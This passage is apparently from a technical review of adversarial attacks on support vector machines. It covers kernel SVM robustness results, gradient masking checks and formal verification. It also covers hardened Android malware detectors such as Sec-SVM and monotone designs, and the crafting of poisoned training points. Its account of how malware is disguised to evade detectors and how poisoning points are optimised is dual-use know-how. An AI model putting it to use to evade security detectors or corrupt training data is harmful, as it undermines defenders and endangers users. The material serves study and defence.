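Rejection also takes computing time, because a Gaussian SVM compares each input with all its support vectors. For the colour photographs, Crecchi and colleagues counted 25,555 support vectors in deep neural rejection and 5,257 in the single-layer version. Their method, FADER, replaces the SVMs with small networks that learn their own reference points. The single-layer system then needed only 100 reference points, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.5 to 91.1 per cent. They report no loss for deep neural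 rejection either, although its accuracy fell from 91.3 to 89.2 per cent.

Legitimate data also change over time. If typical legitimate inputs in the one-feature example drift from 2 to 4, the SVM with b = 0.2 flags them, while the one with b = −0.2 still accepts them. An SVM that tightly encloses the legitimate class must therefore be retrained more often, which gives an attacker more chances to tamper with the training data.

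Distance is a poor guide to whether an input is legitimate when there are many features. If two legitimate inputs differ by 0.1 in every feature and γ = 0.5, their similarity is 0.995 with one feature but only 0.02 with 784, so a tight region may exclude ordinary inputs. A smaller γ widens the region to include them, but also lets in attacks. With 784 features, the two legitimate inputs are 2.8 apart, so an attacker can change one feature of an input by 1, ten times the usual variation, and the result will still be closer to the original than the other legitimate input is.

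Distances between a network's features can be misleading too. Melis and colleagues changed the robot's images by a fixed distance of 10 in pixel space. Random changes moved the features by 0.022 on average, and adversarial changes moved them by 2.386, about 108 times as far. A barely visible change can therefore move an image's features across the empty space to where another object's examples lie. Redrawing the SVM's boundary can't prevent that, so the designer would have to change the network that produces the features.

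## Are kernel SVMs harder to fool than neural networks?

Kernel SVMs withstand larger changes than ordinary neural networks in some tests on simple greyscale images but not in other tests, and there is little evidence about harder tasks. In a detailed comparison from 2026, the most robust models were relatives of the SVM trained with a different loss. Older results are hard to interpret because a gradient attack can fail on a Gaussian SVM even when a fairly small change would fool it.

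### Conflicting results

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reported that a Gaussian SVM was accurate and fairly robust on handwritten digits, an easy task. In a further experiment, small changes fooled every classifier tested. Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, found that kernel classifiers and neural networks fail in similar ways. Wang also found theoretical evidence that accuracy and robustness usually conflict, and concluded that designers who want a robust classifier have to aim for robustness explicitly.

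Han and Rubinstein were more optimistic in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*. They argued that a suitably narrow Gaussian kernel makes an SVM much more robust without reducing its accuracy. They attacked SVMs that separated pairs of digits, using up to 30 steps of gradient descent. These are the results for making a 3 pass for a 4:

| γ | SVM accuracy | Attack success |
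|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% |

The same attack always succeeded against linear SVMs. On a spam dataset, raising γ from 0.2 to 100 cut the success rate for disguised spam from 41.8 to 13.3 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 91 per cent.

### Why descent fails on a narrow kernel

A support vector at distance r from the input contributes to the gradient in proportion to 2γr·exp(−γr²). At a distance of 5, this expression equals 0.08 when γ = 0.01 but only 0.00002 when γ = 0.5, so a large γ can cause the vanishing gradient problem. Taking longer steps doesn't solve it, because the few support vectors nearest the input still determine the gradient's direction.

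The earlier one-feature SVM, with a malicious support vector at 0, a legitimate one at 2 and b = 0, shows how gradient descent can fail. Suppose the attacker starts at −1. Moving right brings the input closer to both support vectors. With γ = 0.1, the legitimate one affects the gradient more, so descent moves right and crosses the boundary at 1. With γ = 0.5, the malicious one affects it more, so descent moves left and never succeeds. The direction switches at γ = (ln 3)/8 ≈ 0.14. The boundary is 2 units away in both cases, so the narrower kernel stops the attack without increasing the change needed to evade the SVM.

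Han and Rubinstein call the sudden drop in success a phase transition. They found that they could predict it from the share of support vectors that lie within 2/√γ of a support vector from the opposite class. For the 3s in the table, this share was 100 per cent at γ = 0.025, 61.7 per cent at 0.05 and 0.3 per cent at 0.125. But the share only predicts when this particular attack will fail, not when the SVM is secure.

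Their own improved attack makes the difference clear. It applies to SVMs with several classes, where each class has its own score, and it lowers the ratio f₁/f₂ of the highest score to the second highest. The gradient of this ratio is

(f₂∇f₁ − f₁∇f₂) / f₂²

If f₁ = 0.6 and f₂ = 0.01, the attack gives the gradient of f₂ 60 times the weight of the gradient of f₁. It therefore moves the input towards the second class, not just away from the first. On all ten digits with γ = 0.5, it raised the success rate from about 24 to 100 per cent. Attacks computed on one SVM also fooled SVMs trained on separate images 65 to 72 per cent of the time.

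On another set of digits, from US postal envelopes, the success rate rose only from 38.2 to 71.2 per cent. The second score was negative there, and in that case lowering the ratio may achieve nothing. The method is also useless against a two-class SVM, because its two scores are g and −g and their ratio is always −1. An attacker can instead add the mimicry term or compute the gradient on a copy of the SVM with a wider kernel.

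### Kernel machines against neural networks

Yadav and colleagues compared kernel machines with neural networks on five image datasets and three tabular datasets. Most of their results are for small greyscale images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) and digits (QMNIST). Besides SVMs, they tested kernel logistic regression (KLR), which uses the logistic loss, and kernel ridge regression, which uses squared error. Each used either a Gaussian kernel or a Laplacian kernel, defined here as exp(−‖x − z‖/σ) with Euclidean distance. The neural networks were a fully connected network, a small image network called LeNet and a much larger one called WideResNet. For each type of model, they chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on unaltered images.

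The white-box attackers knew the model and used projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps changes to the input within a fixed budget, and AutoPGD, its adaptive version. The black-box attacker saw only the model's outputs. In the results below, the budget is the most that PGD could change each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, so 40/255 is about 16 per cent of the brightness range.

| Classifier | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, no attack | 20/255 | 40/255 |
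|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 30.7% | 0.1% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 95.5% | 57.6% | 4.1% |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6% | 50.7% | 8.3% | 93.1% | 49.5% | 3.9% |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 90.5% | 60.4% | 11.4% |
| Laplacian KLR | 88.2% | 73.0% | 48.2% | 92.3% | 62.6% | 12.5% |

On Fashion-MNIST, both SVMs were clearly more robust than LeNet and almost as accurate without an attack. On KMNIST, however, the Gaussian SVM did worse than LeNet at every budget up to 40/255, and the Laplacian SVM overtook LeNet only at 20/255. Yadav and colleagues' general statement that kernel SVMs outperform LeNet is therefore too strong.

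The largest gains came from Gaussian KLR. On KMNIST, at a budget of 40/255, it was 73.4 per cent accurate, compared with 28.0 per cent for a LeNet and 20.1 per cent for a fully connected network, both adversarially trained. Those networks had been trained against changes of only 16/255, much smaller than those in this test. The Gaussian SVM was less robust than both networks at the same budget, with an accuracy of 16.2 per cent according to the paper's main text and 3.9 per cent according to its detailed results.

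KLR is somewhat less accurate than the SVM when there is no attack. On Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian KLR scored 87.0 per cent and the Gaussian SVM scored 89.6 per cent. KLR's greater robustness may not come from the logistic loss, because Yadav and colleagues also searched different ranges of kernel widths for the two models and trained them with different algorithms.

### Colour photographs and tabular records

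The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Yadav and colleagues tested kernel ridge regression and a variant that learns which features matter, but no SVMs, on five pairs of classes. The kernel machines beat the fully connected network by up to 4 percentage points on four of the five pairs. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines to attacks limited by Euclidean distance, and more robust to attacks limited by the change to each pixel.

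One of the tabular datasets concerned phishing websites, the only security task in the comparison. The attack had to produce records with plausible combinations of values. As the attack budget increased over three levels, accuracy was 42.0, 38.1 and 31.5 per cent for the neural network, and 31.1, 36.8 and 32.2 per cent for kernel ridge regression. The feature-learning variant did better than both. These percentages cover only the altered records that met the constraints, so each model was scored on different records. On census data about income, the neural network was clearly the most robust.

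Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks were designed for neural networks, so their results may overstate how robust kernel machines are. They think this is unlikely because they expect kernel scores to vary smoothly enough for gradient attacks to work. They also note that they used fairly simple datasets, considered only changes that keep an image within a set distance of the original, and offer no theoretical guarantee that kernel machines are more robust.

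### Checking for gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients mislead the attacker even though effective attacks exist. One way to detect it is to run an attack that never uses the model's gradient. The black-box attack in this comparison, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), works as follows:

1. Add a tiny random pattern to the input and record the model's loss.
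2. Subtract the same pattern from the input and record the loss again.
3. Use the difference to estimate how the loss changes along that pattern.
4. Average the estimates from several patterns and move the input in the resulting direction.

SPSA's gradient estimate is noisy, so SPSA normally does less damage than PGD. If it does more, the gradients PGD follows are misleading. Yadav and colleagues found this in classifiers that approximate a Laplacian kernel with random features to save computing time. With 50,000 random features, one kept 71.15 per cent accuracy on KMNIST under PGD at 40/255 but only 8.07 per cent under SPSA. The Gaussian SVM showed the normal pattern, with 3.89 per cent under PGD and 58.86 per cent under SPSA.

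A normal pattern of results doesn't rule out masking, however. SPSA changes each pixel by at most 0.001 when it estimates the slope, so it fails in flat regions, as PGD does. For most models it also used sixteen random patterns, which give only a rough estimate for an image with 784 pixels. Yadav and colleagues ran AutoPGD with only one objective, although Pintor and colleagues had already shown that the choice of objective can make a large difference on Gaussian SVMs.

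The Gaussian SVM does pass Pintor and colleagues' other check, that every attack should succeed given a large enough budget. Its accuracy on KMNIST drops to 0.13 per cent at 55/255. Gaussian KLR's 73.4 per cent deserves more scrutiny. The detailed SPSA results for that model cover Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST. Larger budgets and attacks computed on a copy with a wider kernel would help show whether the figure is real.

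### Width, smoothness and regularisation

Yadav and colleagues also varied the kernel settings one at a time, using kernel ridge regression. They describe a kernel's width by its length scale σ (for the Gaussian kernel, γ = 1/(2σ²)). Narrower Laplacian kernels were generally more robust to large changes but sometimes less accurate without an attack. For Gaussian kernels, the effect of width was less regular and depended on the dataset. They measured both effects with PGD alone, so gradient descent may have failed more often on the narrow kernels, as it did for Han and Rubinstein.

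Kernels also differ in smoothness. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak at each training point, whereas the Gaussian kernel is rounded there. Both belong to the Matérn family, in which a parameter ν sets the smoothness. It is 1/2 for the Laplacian kernel and infinite for the Gaussian. Smoother kernels were less robust on KMNIST, QMNIST and photographs of house numbers, with no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST. Vanishing gradients are a less likely explanation for this difference, because the Laplacian kernel fades more slowly with distance than the Gaussian. With σ = 1, its slope at a distance of 5 is 0.007, about 360 times the Gaussian kernel's.

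Regularisation mattered less, and small and moderate penalties barely changed the results. Strong penalties made the model more robust to large changes on the three greyscale datasets but reduced its accuracy on unaltered images, and they did not consistently help on the house numbers. Han and Rubinstein likewise found that C had much less effect than γ on attacks against Gaussian SVMs. For linear SVMs, raising C from 1,000 to 5,000 reduced the average total change needed to disguise a 1 as a 2 from 22.8 to 18.4.

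### Penalising the input gradient

Yadav and colleagues also propose a way to train kernel machines against changes to the raw input, rather than to the mapped points in the kernel's richer space. If every feature can change by up to ε, a small attack lowers the score by about ε‖∇g(x)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Training therefore penalises this quantity at every training point:

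minimise Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ·g(xᵢ))) + ε Σᵢ ‖∇g(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖g‖²

The last term is the usual regularisation, applied to the weights in the richer space. For a linear classifier the gradient is w everywhere, so the middle term becomes an L1 penalty on the weights. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* proposed a related penalty, Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, based on a lower bound on how much an attacker must change each input.

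The gradient penalty alters the form of the solution. An ordinary kernel machine adds up similarities to the training points, but this one also needs the derivatives of those similarities:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + Σᵢ βᵢ·∇k(x, xᵢ)

Here ∇k is the derivative with respect to the training point xᵢ. Each βᵢ has one entry per feature, so every 784-pixel training image adds 784 further coefficients.

The derivation assumes that the kernel and the loss are both twice differentiable. This excludes the Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak, and the hinge loss, which has a corner at y·g(x) = 1. Yadav and colleagues therefore tested the method only on Gaussian KLR. The slope of the hinge loss is at most 1 in absolute value, so a designer could try the same penalty on an SVM, but neither their proof nor their experiments show how well it would work.

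On KMNIST, the trained model was 88.4 per cent accurate without an attack and 82.4 per cent accurate under an attack with a budget of 20/255. Ordinary Gaussian KLR was still 73.4 per cent accurate at 40/255, so the trained model's advantage at 20/255 is probably at most 9 points. Training was slow, taking about 24 hours on ten classes, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary KLR, 45 seconds for a kernel SVM and 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet. With only two classes the problem is convex, and training took about 15 minutes.

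### Proving that no attack exists

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the model on more inputs. Formal verification gives a lower limit by counting only the inputs it can prove robust. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) introduces SAVer, a verifier that uses abstract interpretation, a software-checking technique that computes with whole sets of inputs at once.

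The simplest version replaces each feature with an interval and computes bounds on the score, as in the earlier one-feature example. These bounds are often too wide because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a feature as independent. If x lies between −1 and 1, it gives x − x a range of −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0. In a kernel SVM, each feature appears once for every support vector, so these errors accumulate.

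SAVer therefore also uses affine forms, which track the source of each variation. A feature between 4 and 6 becomes 5 + e₁, where e₁ lies between −1 and 1. Because e₁ stays the same symbol throughout the calculation, x − x is exactly 0. Squares and exponentials still require approximation, and SAVer collects all the resulting errors in one extra term. In Ranzato and Zanella's example, an SVM with four support vectors and a polynomial kernel classifies the point (5, 1), and each feature can change by up to 1. Affine forms put the score between 0.20 and 3.07, which proves that no allowed change alters the classification, whereas intervals put it between −9.23 and 12.74, a range that includes both classes.

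Ranzato and Zanella compared SAVer's results for SVMs with those of DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks, on the first 100 test images of a standard set of handwritten digits. The table gives the share of images that each verifier certified:

| Largest change per pixel | Gaussian SVM | Polynomial SVM | Adversarially trained network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
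| 0.02 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

The SVM percentages exclude images that the SVM misclassified without an attack, and the network figures were read from a published chart. The Gaussian SVM's results are strong evidence of real robustness, since a certificate doesn't depend on an attack having failed, but they don't show that the networks are easy to fool. Yadav and colleagues' undefended LeNet classified 96.4 per cent of QMNIST digits correctly under PGD at 8/255 (about 0.03), compared with 98.9 per cent without an attack. Much of the gap in the table may therefore arise because networks are harder to verify.

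For a two-class linear SVM, interval analysis is exact, so a successful attack exists if the range of scores includes zero. With more classes, SAVer can fail to certify a safe input even if it analyses every pair of classes exactly, because it counts the votes each class could receive but does not record which votes can occur together. Certification was also harder for images of clothing and for SVMs trained on more data. Ranzato and Zanella attribute the effect of more data to overfitting, though a larger training set also tends to produce more support vectors and so more approximation error.

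## Do hardened SVMs stop disguised malware?

Hardened SVMs make malware harder to disguise, but disguised malware can still get past them. Sec-SVM, the best-known hardened SVM for Android, bases its decision on many features so that changing a few makes little difference. In a 2026 test, attackers who knew the detector had to change about six features instead of one, but still evaded it every time. Detectors in which no feature can lower the malware score block attacks that only add content, but they are less accurate.

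### Changing a program instead of a vector

Many of the attacks described so far are feature-space attacks, which change the numbers (feature values) that describe an input. A malware author needs a problem-space attack, which changes the program itself. A feature-space attack may produce values that no working program has.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on such attacks:

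- The attacker can use only changes that are possible in practice.
- The program must keep its malicious behaviour.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive any cleaning the defender does first, such as stripping out code that can never run.

A single edit can also change several features, because borrowed code brings along other code it depends on. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) tracks these side effects by listing the features each edit adds (+1) and removes (−1). Suppose a linear SVM gives three features the weights (−0.5, 0.8, 0.8). Hiding the second feature alone would lower the score by 0.8, but if the edit also adds the third feature, its full effect is (0, −1, 1) and the score doesn't change. Adding the first feature is the better edit because it lowers the score by 0.5.

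### What DREBIN sees

The Android detector DREBIN describes an app by eight groups of text strings. Four come from the manifest, a file in which the app declares its hardware needs, permissions, components and the kinds of system message it responds to. The other four come from the code: restricted system calls, the permissions the code uses, suspicious calls and network addresses. Each string is a feature with value 1 if present and 0 if absent, so the score is b plus the weights of all the strings in the app. *DeepTrust* describes a training set of 75,000 apps that contained 1,461,078 different strings.

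DREBIN never runs the app, so it can't examine code that the app downloads or decrypts later. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) excluded attacks that hide code this way, because they may leave traces of their own, and studied attackers who make a limited number of small changes. As with other malware, adding features is safer for the attacker than removing them. The app may need the permission being removed, and hiding a system call can introduce other suspicious calls or crash the app.

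### Capping the weights

Sec-SVM, which Demontis and colleagues proposed in the same paper, solves the usual SVM problem with a lower and an upper limit on every weight:

lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every feature k

If no weight in a linear SVM exceeds m in absolute value, the distance formula implies that an attacker must change at least g(x)/m binary features to disguise a malware sample x with score g(x).

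Suppose a malicious app has 16 suspicious features. An ordinary SVM gives four of them a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. With a bias of b = −1, the app scores 3. If two harmless features have weights of −2, adding both lowers the score to −1, and the SVM classifies the app as harmless. Suppose the designer instead limits every weight to between −0.25 and 0.25. The SVM can still give the app a score of 3 by using all 16 suspicious features, but each harmless feature now subtracts at most 0.25, so the attacker needs at least 13 of them to make the score negative.

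The cap works here because the app has many suspicious features. If it had only the original four, the capped score would be 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0, and the SVM would barely detect it even without a disguise. A tight cap can therefore reduce detection, and it also uses more memory because few weights are zero. Demontis and colleagues choose the limits by simulating attacks during validation and maximising a weighted sum of ordinary accuracy and average accuracy under attack.

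In their tests, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60 per cent after two changes, and Sec-SVM's fell that far after 15. They describe Sec-SVM's loss in detection of unaltered malware as slight, and later tests support this. In a 2025 competition, Sec-SVM detected 75.4 per cent of unaltered malware and DREBIN 77.3 per cent, both with false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of legitimate apps. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports F1, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct. In the first month of testing, F1 was 78.7 per cent for Sec-SVM and 81.7 per cent for the standard SVM.

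### Do the disguised apps still work?

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both detectors by transplanting pieces of legitimate apps into malware, choosing the pieces that lowered the score most once side effects were counted. They trained their own version of Sec-SVM and checked it with Demontis and colleagues. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) report in *More Is Never Less* that the attack produced an evasive version of every malware sample in all four configurations tested.

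Scano and colleagues reran this attack on 100 malware samples and found that the published code seldom produced a usable app. It built four apps for the attack on DREBIN and none for the attack on Sec-SVM. After a repair, it built every app and evaded both detectors each time, but none of the 50 apps they ran worked. A second repair stopped the crashes, but only 32 of the 50 still made the system calls recorded from the original malware, according to the paper's results table (its text gives 38). Pierazzi and colleagues had checked only that their apps could be installed and launched.

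Because of side effects, the transplants also changed more features than expected, averaging 20.7 instead of 5.0 against DREBIN and 26.6 instead of 13.3 against Sec-SVM.

Scano and colleagues' own attack adds or hides individual features instead of transplanting large pieces of code. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the attack evaded both SVMs on all 100 samples, changing an average of 1.0 feature for DREBIN and 6.2 for Sec-SVM. Scano and colleagues ran the behaviour test on 50 disguised apps, and 46 passed. They attribute the four failures to their software tools.

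An attack that edited the feature vector directly, without having to keep the app working, required the same number of changes. The practical constraints therefore gave these detectors almost no extra protection once the attacker had suitable tools. Sec-SVM also did much worse than in 2017, when it still detected 60 per cent of malware after 15 changes. The two tests used different apps and features, and probably different weight limits, so it is hard to say which of these caused the drop.

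### Attackers who see only the answers

Scano and colleagues also tested an attacker who could see the detector's score but not its weights or features. The attacker could make up to 300 edits and send the detector up to 40 versions of each app. The attack evaded DREBIN 94 per cent of the time on one collection of apps and 96 per cent on another. For Sec-SVM, the figures were 96 and 95 per cent. After allowing for apps that failed the behaviour test, all four figures fall to between 86 and 88 per cent. Sec-SVM makes the attacker change more features, but this helps little when changes are easy to make. Even with hundreds of modifications, these apps grew by only 0.65 per cent on average.

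McFadden and colleagues gave their attacker even less information: only the label, "malicious" or "legitimate", for at most 20 versions of each app. The attacker first practised on a surrogate, using reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to learn which pieces of code to add and when to query the target. When the surrogate was the same type of detector as the target but had different training data, these were the results:

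| Target | Type | Malware that evaded it |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | linear | 99.1% |
| Sec-SVM | linear | 98.2% |
| Random forest | decision trees | 93.3% |
| DeepDrebin | neural network | 96.5% |
| RAMDA | neural network | 99.9% |
| HCC | neural network | 98.7% |
| DRMD | neural network | 90.2% |

The average was 96.6 per cent, with 3.6 queries per app. It fell to 73.0 per cent when the surrogate differed from the target in type, features and training period.

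These percentages may be too high for working apps. McFadden and colleagues calculated the effect of each transplant from a list of known feature changes, without rebuilding the apps. Scano and colleagues' results suggest that such lists can miss many side effects and that some of the rebuilt apps would not work.

### SVMs and neural networks in competition

The Robust Android Malware Detection competition of 2025 put SVMs and neural networks through the same tests. Entrants trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 and had to keep false alarms at or below 1 per cent. The organisers then measured detection on 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. *DeepTrust*, which describes the winning entry, reports these detection rates:

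| Detector | No attack | 25 features changed | 50 changed | 100 changed | Attack on real apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT (neural) | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DeepTrust (neural) | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |

In the last column, the attacker could change up to 100 features without knowing the detector or its features. DeepTrust's result in that column was not an official entry. SVM-CB limits the weights of features that are unstable over time. It was designed to cope with natural changes in malware and gave much less protection against attacks than Sec-SVM.

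Sec-SVM clearly beat DREBIN under attack, but it still missed about 85 per cent of malware after 25 changes. DeepTrust did far better, though not all neural networks beat Sec-SVM. C-PCT did worse than Sec-SVM in all three feature-space tests. A single network with mild adversarial training, which was not entered in the competition, did about as well as Sec-SVM, detecting 17.0 per cent of malware after 25 changes and 4.3 per cent after 100.

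DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of networks, and a set of rules decides which network's score counts. The score an attacker is trying to lower can therefore jump when the rules switch to another network. These jumps may make a standard search miss disguises that would work, as happened with deep neural rejection. An attack designed for the sequence would be a better test.

Stronger attacks have already overturned some results for neural malware detectors. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested PAD-SMA, which had stayed more than 83 per cent accurate against 15 earlier attacks that allowed unlimited changes. Their attack, designed for features that are either present or absent, evaded it 94.56 per cent of the time with unlimited changes and 36.34 per cent with fewer than ten. Four other neural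 defences, which use a second model to spot disguised inputs, failed more than 90 per cent of the time under the same ten-change limit. All of these were feature-space attacks.

### Retraining on disguised malware

McFadden and colleagues also tried adversarial training. Over 15 rounds, they attacked each detector with full knowledge and retrained it on the successful disguises. They did this separately with their own learned attack and with the greedy attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, then tested every detector against the learned attack:

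| Detector | Evasion after training on the learned attack | Evasion after training on the greedy attack | F1 before training | F1 after training on the learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 9.8% | 99.9% | 81.7% | 73.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 8.9% | 48.4% | 78.7% | 60.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 12.1% | 79.4% | 80.1% |

Training on the learned attack greatly reduced evasion, but it lowered Sec-SVM's F1 by 18 points. DeepDrebin gained similar protection with no loss of F1. A linear SVM has only one weight per feature, so it may be less able to learn that a harmless feature means something different in disguised malware. Over the following three years, however, Sec-SVM's average F1 was higher with the extra training (32.2 per cent) than without it (24.7 per cent).

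This protection depends on the attacker using code pieces that the detectors were trained against. In another test, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors against only half of the available pieces. The learned attack then evaded seven types of detector an average of 8.7 per cent of the time when limited to that half, but 91.3 per cent when it could use all the pieces.

### Scores that added content can't lower

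A designer can rule out disguises that only add content by setting every lower limit on Sec-SVM's weights to zero. With no negative weights, added features can't lower the score, so malware that the SVM already detects stays detected. A detector whose score never falls as its features increase is called monotone.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that this works for any monotone classifier, provided the attacker can't lower any feature. The presence of a string meets this condition if the attacker can only add strings, but the share of a file made up of a particular byte does not, because adding other bytes lowers it. The paper also proves a converse, that any detector robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features.

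The drawback of a monotone SVM is that it can't count any feature in an app's favour. Suppose a messaging app has all the features of a piece of malware, such as reading contacts and sending texts, but also has many features typical of legitimate software. An ordinary SVM can use those extra features to tell the two apart, but a monotone SVM must give the messaging app a malware score at least as high as the malware's.

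Herzog and colleagues measured this drawback on Android apps. They trained detectors on data from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector and could transplant up to 100 pieces of code into each malicious app. In the last column, the monthly training data also included the disguised apps.

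| Detector | F1, no attack | Detected malware that then evaded | F1 under continuing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 30.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9% | 100% | 5.5% |
| Monotone DREBIN | 23.6% | 0% | 23.6% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 100% | 17.4% |
| Monotone DeepDrebin | 13.1% | 0% | 13.1% |
| MalSets (monotone) | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |

Monotone DREBIN loses about seven points of F1 without an attack, but performs far better than DREBIN or Sec-SVM under attack. The neural network DeepDrebin loses much more F1 when none of its layers can have negative weights.

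MalSets, Herzog and colleagues' own design, avoids much of this loss. A language model turns each string into a list of numbers, and a small network converts that list into a set of signals. For each signal, MalSets keeps only the highest value in the app, so extra content can't lower it. A linear classifier without negative weights then computes the score. The restriction on weights still lowers the F1, which is 48.1 per cent for the same design without it.

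Part of its advantage comes from using every string in an app. The other detectors used only 10,000 selected strings, and with those, 32 per cent of malware had only features that a legitimate app could also have. With all strings, the figure was 3 per cent.

Gimenez and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Windows malware, although they tested no SVMs. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random legitimate one. With 40 features chosen because their values are hard to lower, monotone decision trees had an AUC of 76.2 per cent and ordinary trees had 92.3 per cent. None of the eight attacks evaded the monotone trees, but they evaded the ordinary trees only 1 per cent of the time, so monotonicity provided a guarantee more than a practical gain.

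An attacker can lower many of the several thousand features in one common set. With that set, the monotone trees had an AUC of 92.7 per cent but failed against 26.5 per cent of the malware. Gimenez and colleagues' framework, ERDALT, reduces this problem by learning combinations of features that known attacks can't lower. A neural network trained this way had an AUC of 93.0 per cent and resisted evasion by 96.0 per cent of the malware. The guarantee covers only changes like those in its training examples.

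A monotone detector can still miss malware whose author removes or hides suspicious features. Herzog and colleagues did not test such attacks, while Scano and colleagues' attack on DREBIN and Sec-SVM both added and hid features. Monotonicity also does not protect the training data, since an attacker could add malicious features to legitimate apps before the detector learns from them.

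## How does an attacker craft a training point that damages an SVM?

An attacker can work out how an SVM will change after retraining and move a mislabelled training point in the direction that raises the SVM's error fastest. This works because a trained SVM usually changes smoothly when its training data changes slightly. In tests with 100 training images, one well-placed point sometimes raised the error rate to 15 per cent or more. Attacks on larger training sets have needed dozens to thousands of points.

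### One point moves the boundary

Suppose an SVM with a single feature learns from four points: two legitimate ones (labelled negative) at −4 and −3, and two malicious ones (labelled positive) at 3 and 4. The widest margin puts the boundary at 0. An attacker adds a fifth point at 1 and labels it negative. The closest points from opposite classes are then at 1 and 3, so retraining moves the boundary to 2, halfway between them. The retrained SVM accepts a malicious input at 1.5 that the original would have flagged.

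Moving the attack point further right moves the boundary half as far, until the point reaches 3. There it coincides with a malicious example, so no boundary separates the two classes and an SVM that allows no errors has no solution. An ordinary SVM allows errors with a penalty set by C, and the best place to put the point is then much less obvious.

### An optimisation problem with two levels

The attacker has to choose the point before the defender trains on it. If x_c is the attack point and y_c its label, which the attacker fixes in advance, the problem is to

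maximise L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ·g(xₖ)), where g is the SVM trained on the clean data plus (x_c, y_c)

Crafting a damaging training point is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation contains another. The attacker maximises the SVM's loss at the outer level, and the defender minimises the SVM's training objective at the inner level. The attacker usually must also keep each feature within limits, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel.

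The attacker sums the hinge loss over a validation set, a collection of correctly labelled examples kept out of training, rather than over the training data, because the aim is to cause errors on new inputs. The attacker uses the hinge loss because it tends to rise when the error rate does and has a slope to follow, whereas the number of errors changes in jumps.

Each candidate for x_c produces a different SVM, so the attacker would have to retrain to test each one. With hundreds of features, there are too many candidates to search this way.

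### How the SVM responds to a small move

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to find a good direction from a single trained SVM. The method relies on the three groups of training points described earlier: those beyond the margin (α = 0), those on its edge (α between 0 and C) and those that violate it (α = C).

Now move the attack point by a tiny amount. If the move is small enough, every training point stays in its group. Multipliers at 0 stay at 0 and multipliers at C stay at C, so only b and the multipliers of the edge points can change. They have to change in such a way that every edge point keeps its score of exactly 1 or −1. A mislabelled attack point normally violates the margin, which means that α_c equals C and stays there. For each edge point i, this gives

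Σⱼ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) Δαⱼ + Δb + α_c y_c Δk(xᵢ, x_c) = 0

and the dual problem's condition Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0 becomes

Σⱼ yⱼ Δαⱼ = 0

Both sums run over the edge points, and Δ stands for a small change. The last term of the first equation is the disturbance the attacker causes, and the other terms are the SVM's response. With s edge points, there are s + 1 linear equations in s + 1 unknowns. Their coefficients don't involve the attack point, so the attacker can invert the system once and reuse the result for every feature.

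The solution shows how the score of any validation point changes:

Δg(xₖ) = Σⱼ yⱼ k(xₖ, xⱼ) Δαⱼ + Δb + α_c y_c Δk(xₖ, x_c)

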